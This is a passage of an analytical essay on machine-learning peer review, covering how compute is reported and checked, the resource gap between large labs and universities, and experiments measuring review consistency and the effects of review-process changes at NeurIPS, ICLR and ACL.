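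Reviewers can't verify the compute figures that papers report. If honest authors report 2,304 GPU-hours and careless ones report 576 for the same work, a reviewer who takes both at face value will favor the careless paper. This is a serious problem if reviewers use the totals to rank papers. It matters less if they only want to check whether the baseline got the same treatment as the new method, since authors have little reason to falsely admit that they left a baseline untuned.

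### Bands and ratios

One compromise is to show reviewers a range instead of an exact number. In the company example, suppose the form shows only "more than eight GPUs," which is true of 60 percent of the company's papers and 10 percent of the others. The reviewer's estimated chance that the paper came from the company then rises from 5 to 24 percent, instead of to 68 percent. A range protects anonymity better because it groups the largest clusters with many smaller ones.

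But bands can hide differences that reviewers need to see. If each band covers a factor of ten, the baseline's 100 GPU-hours and the new method's 576 could both fall in the band from 100 to 999, and the comparison would look fair. On the earlier training curve, where error falls as compute to the power −0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut error from 10.0 percent to 8.9, a larger drop than the disputed gain of 0.7 points.

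Narrower bands work better for this purpose. If each band covers a factor of two, the baseline is between 64 and 127 GPU-hours and the new method between 512 and 1,023, so the reviewer knows the new method used 4 to 16 times as much compute. But these bands reveal nearly as much about the size of the cluster as the exact figures do.

Reporting compute as a ratio avoids this trade-off. Authors could tell reviewers that the new method had 5.8 times the baseline's compute in the final run and 23 times when the search is included (2,304 against 100), along with the number of trials for each. The same ratios could describe a project on one GPU or on a thousand, so they don't reveal how much compute the authors have. Reviewers would have no large or small total to hold against the paper, but they would still see that the baseline needs tuning.

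| What reviewers see before the decision | Is the comparison fair? | Hint at the authors' identity | Risk that reviewers punish the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GPU-hours for each method | Clear | Strong for very large budgets | High |
| Bands of a factor of ten | Often unclear | Weaker | Lower |
| Bands of a factor of two | Roughly clear | Nearly as strong as exact figures | High |
| Ratios and numbers of trials | Clear | None from the ratios | Low |
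| Nothing | Unclear | None from the form | Low |

Ratios have limits too. Authors who copied a baseline's score from an older paper may not know how much compute the baseline used and would have to write "unknown," although reviewers could treat that answer as a warning. Reviewers could also still get a rough idea of the total from the model and dataset sizes in the paper. Ratios also don't help a reviewer judge whether the authors have enough compute for another experiment, but the authors can address that in the rebuttal, for instance by saying that the experiment would take four times as long as their main run.

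A paper that claims to save compute has to state the absolute amounts, because they are part of its evidence. For other papers, a conference could show reviewers the relative amounts, collect the exact figures on a form like CVPR's, and publish them with the accepted papers. This would give reviewers enough information to interpret the result and readers enough to repeat it.

### Can anyone check the figures?

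Authors can understate their compute without lying by leaving out failed runs. In Hao's survey, nearly half of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers listed. For CVPR, authors ticked a box to confirm that their forms were accurate.

Reviewers can use arithmetic to check the compute reported for the final run. If the running example reported 100 GPU-hours for its 8.3 × 10²⁰ operations, each GPU would have had to average 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, almost six times the assumed speed. This check can catch an impossible figure for one run, but it doesn't cover the compute used in the search.

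Training logs give stronger evidence because they record when each run took place and how busy the GPUs were. CVPR supplied a tool that removes names, file paths, project names and run identifiers before authors upload the logs. But authors choose which logs to upload, so reviewers can confirm the runs in the logs but can't tell whether others are missing. A cluster's own job record is more complete. Strubell and colleagues could count the 4,789 jobs behind one of their papers only because they had such a record.

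Reviewers could also rerun a paper's code, but they are not required to. ARR does not ask for it, and in 2025 CVPR told reviewers that checking submitted code was optional. Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code, now do much of the work that used to make reproduction slow. In July 2026, after ICML had accepted its papers, an effort began to use these agents to reproduce papers across the whole conference.

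ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to point an agent at a paper of their choice from the conference between July 15 and August 2. Participants published a logbook, ideally with one page per claim, recording their experiments, simplifications, failures and results. An automated judge checked the logbooks and put verified claims on a leaderboard. Several people could attempt the same paper independently. To award the $4,000 in prizes, the organizers read the logbooks themselves instead of relying on leaderboard points.

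The announcement describes the procedure but not the outcome, so it is evidence of what such an effort can attempt, but not of how many ICML papers held up. The budget alone rules out many experiments, because the first 750 participants to ask received $20 each in GPU credit. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $20 buys 8 GPU-hours, while the 576-hour run would cost $1,440. All 750 credits would pay for about ten such runs, or less than one GPU-hour for each of the 6,552 accepted papers.

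Eight GPU-hours are enough to test a released model on a benchmark, recompute a table from saved outputs, or repeat a small experiment in full, but each of the 30 search trials in the running example took 57.6 GPU-hours. Participants without enough compute for the original experiment could try a smaller version, but a failure at small scale would not refute the paper, because some gains appear only in larger models. Participants with their own hardware could go further. The papers that need the most compute are therefore the least likely to be checked independently, and their readers depend most on the authors' figures.

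Compute disclosure makes low-budget reproduction easier, since someone with $20 has to know what an experiment costs before choosing it. A successful rerun also provides an independent check on the reported running time for that run. It cannot show how many other runs came first, because released code usually reproduces only the configuration that worked.

Conferences could use random audits to check the compute that papers report. Suppose a conference with 4,000 accepted papers drew 80 at random and asked their authors for the job records of the whole project. If a tenth of all accepted papers had badly understated their compute, the audit would find about eight of them, and the organizers could estimate the share at 10 percent, give or take about 7 points. Each paper would have only a 2 percent chance of being audited, so the audit would do more to measure the problem than to deter it.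 Some companies would refuse to hand over their records, as CVPR anticipated when it accepted proprietary constraints as a reason for leaving its compute reporting form blank.

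## Should the standard depend on the resources the authors had?

Even if a conference shows reviewers how much compute went into each paper, they must still decide whether a group with four GPUs has to meet the same standard as a company with four thousand. One view is that reviewers should judge a result by what readers learn from it, regardless of who funded it. Another is that a uniform standard favors the groups with the most compute, because a group's compute limits which questions it can study.

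### What only large runs have taught

The best-known argument for large-scale work is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin." He attributes this to the falling price of compute. Researchers usually act as if their compute were fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people know about the task. This helps for the length of a typical project, but soon afterward much more compute becomes available, and a general method that can use it performs better.

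If Sutton is right, a comparison that uses little compute can favor the wrong method. Suppose a method with built-in knowledge scores 80 after 100 GPU-hours and gains one point each time the compute doubles, while a general method scores 77 and gains two. They tie at 800 GPU-hours, and the general method leads after that. A group limited to 200 GPU-hours would correctly report that the method with built-in knowledge scores higher, and only a group with more compute could see the general method overtake it. But the essay is about which methods last, and it gives no reason to think that every large run is informative.

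GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, is the standard example of a finding that took a large training run. Earlier models usually needed further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after reading a few examples in its input, an ability called few-shot learning. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the ability grew greatly with size. NeurIPS (2020) gave the paper one of its three best-paper awards, and the committee called the result "very surprising." The committee considered only the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, so the reviewers had rated the paper highly too.

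GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 380 times as many as the 576 GPU-hour run in the running example. The same type of GPU would need about 219,000 GPU-hours, which is more than six years on four GPUs, the median in recent papers. A university group that had the idea of training a much larger model could not have found out what such a model can do.

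DeepMind's Chinchilla paper studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its Chinchilla model, trained in that proportion, outperformed larger ones. Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, named the work an outstanding paper because it changed how researchers think about scale.

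The value of this result is easy to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the standard formula for a language model's loss, with p parameters and d training tokens, to DeepMind's results:

loss = 1.82 + 482/p^0.348 + 2,085/d^0.366

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the formula gives a loss of about 2.01 for a model with its size and amount of training text. A model with 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens would take the same compute and reach about 1.99. Although this gap is small, a well-proportioned model could match GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute, saving some 85,000 GPU-hours. The estimate is rough because GPT-3 was trained on different text from DeepMind's models. Groups with small budgets can use the same rule, so a study that only a large company could afford made training cheaper for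 them too.

### Is a very large run "only engineering"?

NeurIPS published the four reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. One reviewer called it "seminal" and offered to fight for it. Another saw "a lack of scientific contributions and insights" because the main difference from GPT-2, the previous model, was scale. This reviewer also thought it unfair to compare GPT-3 with much smaller models, but still supported accepting the paper for its engineering and empirical findings.

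The complaint of mere engineering is a fair description, since OpenAI barely changed the design, but it is a poor reason for rejection because a known design can still give an unexpected result. The enthusiastic reviewer and the award committee both considered few-shot learning at this level unforeseen. The complaint would have been much stronger if everyone had known in advance what the larger model would do.

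One very large run can show that a model of a certain design, trained in a certain way, can do something, but not why it succeeded. GPT-3 had both more parameters and more training text than GPT-2, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects. Another reviewer pointed out that the high scores could mean either that large models reason surprisingly well or that the tests can be passed without reasoning.

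A single training run also doesn't show that the result needed so much compute, and the Chinchilla formula suggests that GPT-3 used more than it had to. It doesn't show how much a second run would differ, either. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, and the steady trend across all eight sizes makes it less likely that the largest model's result was a fluke. But the trend supports conclusions only within the range of sizes tested, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue at 1,000 times the size, as the skeptical reviewer asked.

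These uncertainties are harder to reduce when a company withholds the weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) or the training data. For example, a bug let some test questions into GPT-3's training text. OpenAI disclosed this and checked the scores on cleaned versions of the tests, but outsiders could not repeat that check without the training text. The table shows how much others can verify, depending on what the authors release.

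| What the authors release | What others can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | Whether the numbers are consistent with each other | Nearly everything else |
| Size, training text and loss of every run | Whether the fitted curves and conclusions follow from the runs | That the runs took place as described |
| The weights | The reported scores, and performance on new tests | That no test questions were in the training data |
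| The weights and the training data | Whether test questions leaked | That a second full run would give a similar model |

Outsiders can find errors in a compute-intensive paper from the results of its runs alone, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did with the Chinchilla paper. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 points from a published scatter plot, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They found that one of the paper's three analyses implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two gave about 20. That analysis also had a confidence interval so narrow that it would have required some 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and with the error corrected, that analysis also gave about 20.

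Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed from those given by a standard formula for all 50 models it listed, by 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. The ratio of about 20 held whichever counts they used. Neither group had to train a language model to find these problems, which the reviewers and the award committee had missed. A table of every run's results would have made the checks easier, and DeepMind could have published one with almost no effort.

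A uniform standard can therefore require more disclosure from larger runs. A group with eight GPUs and the code can repeat the 576 GPU-hour experiment in three days. Hardly anyone can repeat GPT-3, so readers need other evidence to reach the same confidence in it. NeurIPS's 2020 review form did not clearly separate whether a paper gives enough detail to repeat its experiments from whether others have the resources to do so. This probably explains why three of GPT-3's reviewers answered "yes" to the question on reproducibility, while the fourth answered "no" and called the work "virtually irreproducible" outside a few large laboratories, though "not necessarily a weakness per se."

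### Would companies stop submitting?

Demanding more from large runs could drive companies away from peer review, as a participant in the 2022 seminar on efficiency feared. The field would then lose papers that universities lack the computing resources to produce. One of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025 went to researchers behind Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of language models. They compared more than 30 versions of one component in models with up to 15 billion parameters, and found that adding a simple gate consistently improved performance. The award committee of NeurIPS (2025) wrote that the work was possible only with industrial computing resources, and praised the researchers for sharing their results amid "a move away from open sharing" of findings about large language models.

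Companies still take part in conferences, and they contributed to most of the winning papers at CVPR 2026, for example. But full, reviewed accounts of their main language models have become rarer. In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published a paper on R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. According to Nature Asia's contents page, *Volume 645 Number 8081*, R1 was the first major language model to go through review at an academic journal. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes it more broadly as probably the first to go through peer review, but NeurIPS had reviewed GPT-3 five years earlier. The same issue of *Nature* carried an editorial asking other companies to submit their models.

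In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model in human terms and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used for training. These changes are modest, but a company's own report has no outside reviewer who can insist on them. Debate continued after the paper was accepted. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* introduces a critical commentary on the R1 study and discusses what standards people should use to judge a large model as a scientific achievement.

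It is unclear how much reviewers influence what companies publish. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons for a company to publish, such as attracting staff and investors or stopping rivals from patenting an idea. The reasons for secrecy include protecting intellectual property and preventing misuse. Asking for a table of training runs makes publishing slightly less attractive, but a company that considers its methods valuable would probably keep them secret even if reviewers were lenient. Lenient review would achieve little if it let companies publish scores that nobody can check, because they can already put those on their own websites.

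### Who gets to ask the questions

The case for taking unequal resources into account starts with a change in the hardware researchers use. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, argue that until about 2012 most AI researchers used the same general-purpose processors, so they competed mainly on ideas. That year, the winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest showed how well neural networks worked when trained on GPUs. Neural networks were decades old by then, and GPUs had been popular mainly for video games.

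Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery," which Ahmed and Wahed discuss, argues that the available hardware can decide which line of research succeeds, whatever the merits of the alternatives. This complicates Sutton's argument. A method that keeps improving with more compute may do so partly because it suits GPUs, and a rival that runs slowly on them may never get a fair test. A reviewer can't detect this from a results table or from a comparison matched in GPU-hours.

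Ahmed and Wahed also tried to measure how deep learning (the use of large neural networks) affected publishing by different institutions. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, and used conferences that deep learning had hardly affected to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, and the 50 highest-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

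Compute is only part of the explanation. Firms also had large private datasets, and they hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a study that Ahmed and Wahed cite. As evidence for the role of compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared the vocabulary of papers and found that large firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did. An advantage in compute could explain this difference, but so could an advantage in staff or data.

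The gap is widest for large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues looked at the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories produced about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s, but about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. These figures show who trained large models, not who had the most useful ideas. Universities have turned to studying models that companies release. By 2021, 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3 percent of the total, studied or experimented with BERT, a language model from Google.

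This division of labor works only if companies release their models. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81 percent of all-academic teams published their code, while the estimate from a statistical model for all-industry teams was about 49 percent. The sample is small, but if industry teams do release less, the papers that are most expensive for outsiders to repeat would also come with the least material.

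In a 2021 survey by Lee and colleagues, 229 people said how many GPUs they had access to, and about 62 percent of them had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6 percent of all the GPUs reported. The real concentration could be lower, because colleagues at one company may have counted the same cluster. Chen and colleagues found that, among published language-processing papers that gave the number of GPUs, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025. This may mean that access improved, or that papers using one or two GPUs became harder to publish.

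Sanctions, as well as money, can limit access to hardware. In *The exclusionary costs of large-scale computing*, Liu and Sakha describe a woman in Iran who asked her sister abroad to buy her a GPU because sanctions keep her from buying one. The few that reach Iran are expensive and usually out of date. They doubt that handing out hardware is enough, since it can deepen the field's dependence on hardware that only a few organizations control.

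*The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper accepted at ICML in 2026, argues that concentrated compute shapes which questions people ask, which results others can reproduce, and who sets the agenda. It rejects the common view that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own. Growth figures support the paper's position. A 2022 study cited by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, compute grows about 1,000-fold in five years. The hardware in the median language-processing paper became about 14 times as fast between 2020 and 2025. Hardware speed and total compute are different measures, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

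However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Musser and colleagues in which most academic researchers did not see compute as their main constraint. Hao and colleagues found no strong correlation between the compute used for a foundation-model paper and whether its authors worked in universities or companies, although Chen and colleagues did find that papers with industry authors reported using more. In Lee's survey, researchers at large companies were only slightly less likely than others to say that more compute would make their work more valuable, so wanting more compute is weak evidence that a researcher is excluded by a lack of it. But researchers also adapt to having little compute, and one who gave up on training large models years ago and now studies theory may honestly report that compute is no constraint.

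### Three allowances and anonymous review

People who want reviewers to allow for unequal resources may want them to accept weaker evidence from groups with little compute, accept narrower claims, or give more credit to kinds of research that take little compute. These proposals have very different consequences. A useful test of each is whether reviewers could apply it under double-blind review, which normally hides the authors' resources.

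Accepting single runs from groups with little compute would weaken the evidence for their results. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and the score of each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If authors run each method once, the new one will lead by 0.7 points or more about 16 percent of the time. If they run each five times and compare the averages, that happens about 1 percent of the time. A conference that accepted single runs from these groups would therefore publish many more false gains, and other groups with little compute would suffer most, because they would be least able to rerun the experiments and discover the mistake.

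Making allowances for authors with few resources is unwise, and anonymous review also makes it unworkable. A reviewer who sees an experiment on two GPUs cannot tell whether the authors had only two or kept hundreds for another project. A rich group could submit a careless small experiment and receive the leniency meant for others. Reviewers would also have a reason to guess where a paper came from, which double-blind review tries to prevent. A statement of available resources would not help much, since nobody could verify it without learning who the authors were.

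Reviewers can accept a narrower claim without knowing anything about the authors, because they only need to compare the claim with the evidence. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), another ICML position paper, bases its approach on narrower claims. It proposes that authors state an idea about how models work, derive a pattern the idea predicts, and design the smallest experiment that could reveal the pattern.

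The paper's invented example is a study of whether language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The authors test three open models on prompts of 10 to 200 tokens. A reviewer might ask why they stopped at 200 tokens or left out the newest commercial models, and Diaz-Rodriguez rightly answers that the claim needs neither. But the authors also attribute the pattern to attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh the words in their input, and their only control is a simple recurrent network, an older design without attention. That network would probably differ in size and training too, so the absence of the pattern there would not show that attention is the cause. A reviewer should raise this however few GPUs the authors had.

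However, a version of the GPT-3 paper with narrower claims could not have shown what a model with 175 billion parameters does. A group with four GPUs can publish sound work under this rule, but it still can't study some of the questions that the field finds most interesting.

The argument from inequality is strongest when reviewers judge significance, because no experiment determines how interesting a question is. Reviewers who regard only frontier-scale results as significant in effect rate work as less important because its authors had smaller budgets. They can correct this without knowing who the authors are, by giving full credit to proofs, careful evaluations of released models, replications and tests of small mechanisms. The NeurIPS awards show that this is possible. Two of the three best papers in 2020 were theoretical, and one of the runners-up in 2025 solved a 30-year-old problem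 in learning theory.

The compute-inequality position paper proposes separate benchmark tracks for low-compute work. A compute limit applies to the experiments, so anonymous authors can comply with it. The organizers would have to decide what counts toward the limit. In the running example, the final run would fit into a track capped at 1,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project would not, since the search brought the total to 2,304. A wealthy group could also tune its method on a large cluster and submit only the last run. *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia*, a personal essay from 2026, also calls for separate tracks, with their own criteria for theory and analysis. Hiring committees might value a separate track less than the main one.

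The position paper also proposes that conferences require lightweight baselines, presumably small models that most groups can run. This would add work only for groups with large budgets. Suppose a company compares two methods at 7 billion parameters. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it did in the earlier examples, each run takes about 28,000 GPU-hours. Repeating the comparison at 250 million parameters takes 36 GPU-hours per method, or about 0.1 percent as much. A university group could then test its own idea against the company's method at that size. Readers would also learn whether the ranking changed between the two sizes.

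Diaz-Rodriguez describes the opposing view that inequality is a serious social problem but should not shape standards of evidence, and that funding and policy are the right remedies. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that norms that exclude many researchers harm knowledge as well as justice. This is convincing about which questions deserve credit. It does not show that a single noisy run is more reliable when its authors have few resources, and Diaz-Rodriguez does not ask reviewers to treat it that way.

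Reviewers also see only the projects that someone could afford to finish. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues therefore recommend publicly funded compute for work that companies are unlikely to do enough of, such as testing large models independently or building models for neglected tropical diseases, which offer little profit. A university group with 219,000 GPU-hours could train a model the size of GPT-3 and publish the weights, the data and the results of every run. Reviewers could then hold its paper to the same standard as a company's.

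## Do changes in review criteria change which papers are published?

Whatever criteria a conference adopts, three or four reviewers apply them to each paper, and a different group might reach a different decision. NeurIPS has twice measured how often this happens by sending the same papers to two committees.

### The same paper, two committees

In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions to be reviewed by two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors answered each committee's reviews separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. Both committees accepted 22 papers. One accepted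 21 more and the other 22 more, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). They copied a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the copying. The two committees disagreed on 203 (23.0 percent) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. A paper that one committee accepted had a 50.6 percent chance of rejection by the other, and a paper that one rejected had a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance by the other.

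Authors were told to answer both sets of reviews independently, but for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher scores, which may have widened the gap.

Two committees that each accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random would disagree on 35.1 percent of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Disagreement under actual reviewing was therefore about a third lower than chance would produce. The chairs also recorded which decisions could easily have gone the other way, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate what would happen if the conference were more or less selective.

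| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same share if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or highlights | 3.1 percent | 88.8 percent | 96.9 percent |
| All except the weakest acceptances | 16.0 percent | 63.2 percent | 84.0 percent |
| Actual decisions | 22.7 percent | 50.6 percent | 77.3 percent |
| Actual decisions plus near misses | 34.4 percent | 42.7 percent | 65.6 percent |

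The committees' agreement in the top row is close to chance. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or highlights and agreed on three. A conference stricter than NeurIPS would therefore publish a more arbitrary selection, but accepting somewhat more papers than NeurIPS does would not make the selection more arbitrary.

Much of the disagreement comes from reviewers' personal opinions. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each 2014 score as

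yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the part of paper i's score that all reviewers share, bⱼ is how generous reviewer j is in general, and εᵢⱼ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of the three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With differences in generosity removed, about half of the variation in scores, 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), is opinion that other reviewers do not share.

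Even this model may be too optimistic. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel much of their personal opinion, so the model predicts that the average scores of two committees will correlate at about 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), this is likely because reviewers of the same paper see each other's scores and converge, and a model then counts their agreement as evidence of the paper's quality.

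Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. When Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted disagreement on 21.9 percent of the papers that reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent. The ICLR rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than estimated.

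### Why noise hides the effect of a rule

Suppose a conference starts to credit efficiency, and researchers resubmit 100 rejected papers on efficient methods unchanged. By the 2021 figures, about 15 would be accepted even if every reviewer ignored the new rule. Comparing acceptance rates across years is not a much better test. If the conference receives 400 such papers a year and accepts 25 percent, chance alone can move the rate by about six points from one year to the next. Authors may also respond to the rule by submitting different papers or describing the same papers differently.

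A review rule probably matters most for papers near the borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked chairs why two committees had reached different decisions on the same paper. In 48 percent of the answers, the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or close earlier work. A rule that tells reviewers to check for a specific problem, such as an untuned baseline, might reduce such disagreements.

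However, more agreement isn't always better. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose the papers with the most references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Benchmark scores are a more plausible criterion, and reviewers who accepted only record scores might agree more often than they do now. Guidelines that discourage this may therefore reduce consistency. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the scores identify good papers.

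Reviewers' overall scores are a weak guide to later influence. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. If citations are a fair measure, reviewers seem better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

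The organizers of ICLR 2025 ran a randomized trial of a system that suggests improvements to reviews, so differences between the groups can't come from self-selection. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used five language models in sequence to look for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

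Thakkar and colleagues assigned a third of the papers to receive no feedback on their reviews, a third to receive it on half, and a third to receive it on all. Reviewers changed 26.6 percent of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of the control reviews. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback. Counting those reviews, reviewers changed at least 22.4 percent of the reviews selected for feedback, more than twice the control rate.

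The revised reviews were better, but the average effect was small. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. All the pairs came from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. Reviewers who revised added about 80 words, but they chose to revise, and people who submitted early were more likely to do so. Across all reviews, being selected for feedback added an average of 14 words. Authors then wrote replies 6 percent longer.

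The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 11,550 papers in the trial, the margin of error is roughly 1.8 points. The feedback may have had no effect on acceptance or raised the rate by up to about three points, but a larger effect is unlikely.

The trial changed how reviewers expressed their criticism but did not change their criteria. The designers built the system to improve existing comments without adding new ones, and it was not given the scores. The trial's results are consistent with the smaller experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, in which students with guidelines often softened a review's tone while keeping its objection.

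Clearer comments can also mean more work for authors. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. After the system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset, a more specific request that also called for a new experiment. In another common type of feedback, the system asked reviewers to name the analyses or baselines they wanted. One example can't show whether the trial increased the compute that reviewers demanded, but the trial's data could.

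### Soundness and excitement at ACL 2023

Earlier ACL conferences had asked reviewers for one overall recommendation. The ACL 2023 chairs replaced it with separate scores for soundness and excitement, and ACL told reviewers to leave novelty and excitement out of the soundness score. The chairs wanted every sound paper to appear at least in Findings, the second tier, and reserved the main program for work that was also exciting. ACL explained that a low excitement score may only mean that the reviewers didn't share the author's interests.

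In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) measured agreement among three reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement. It was 0.32 at EMNLP 2022 and 0.35 at EACL 2023 for the old single score, so splitting the score into soundness and excitement did not make reviewers more consistent.

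Rogers and colleagues find the raw agreement rates more encouraging. When they reduced each score to a yes or no, reviewers of accepted papers agreed on soundness 77 percent of the time and on excitement 37 percent of the time. But reviewers considered nearly all accepted papers sound, so they would often agree even if they were judging poorly. Alpha for the same soundness judgments was 0.03, no better than chance. The soundness and excitement scores also correlated at 0.68, perhaps because unsound work is rarely exciting, or because reviewers who dislike a topic look harder for flaws.

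The chairs published papers that divided reviewers on excitement. In the main program, 39 percent of papers had one reviewer who was not excited, and 37 percent of Findings papers had excited only one of three reviewers. But area chairs had always been able to overrule a lukewarm reviewer. ACL also had no control group that used the old form, and the chairs changed how they matched reviewers to papers that year, so nobody can tell which of the published papers the old form would have excluded.

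ACL's treatment of short papers is a better test of whether instructions to reviewers change outcomes. These four-page papers have room for fewer experiments, and reviewers had long scored them lower. The 2023 chairs warned reviewers about this, wrote a separate definition of soundness for short papers and gave them their own acceptance quota. ACL still accepted only 16.5 percent of them to the main program, compared with 23.5 percent of long papers, because reviewers continued to score them lower. Short papers may be weaker on average, but the chairs had hoped for a smaller gap.

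Part of the problem is that some reviewers do not read instructions. In the ACL exit survey, 13.4 percent of respondents said they would probably never spend time on training in any format. Only 11.4 percent of reviewers answered, and the rest were probably no more willing to train.

### Checklists, code and badges

Programs to improve reproducibility ask authors to do more but mostly don't address what reviewers should value. In 2019, NeurIPS began expecting authors of accepted papers with new algorithms to release their code, requiring every author to fill in a reproducibility checklist, and inviting volunteers to repeat published experiments.

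Authors responded quickly to the policy, which had no penalty. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74.4 percent of accepted papers linked to code in their final version, up from less than half the year before. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since ICML reached 67 percent in 2019 with a different policy.

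The volunteers, many of them students doing course projects, claimed 173 papers for reproduction. Some people had objected that it is impractical for a reviewer, or even most researchers, to repeat large experiments. Pineau and colleagues replied that others had reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months of their release. This shows that somebody can repeat such work, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has four papers to review and no cluster.

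Reviewers looked at the code in only 2,255 of the 5,298 reviews that recorded it as available, and found it useful in 1,315. Papers with code scored higher, and "yes" answers on many checklist items were associated with higher acceptance rates. But authors who finish their work early and carefully can more easily answer "yes", so the checklist may identify better papers without improving them. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence of an effect on quality.

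The language-processing conferences introduced their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 responses to it. They compared authors' answers for accepted papers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, and found that authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced. The comparison favors the checklist, because authors may overstate what their papers contain. At NeurIPS 2019, for example, reviewers confirmed only 71.5 percent of authors' claims to have provided code. Reporting also stopped improving within the year that Magnusson and colleagues studied.

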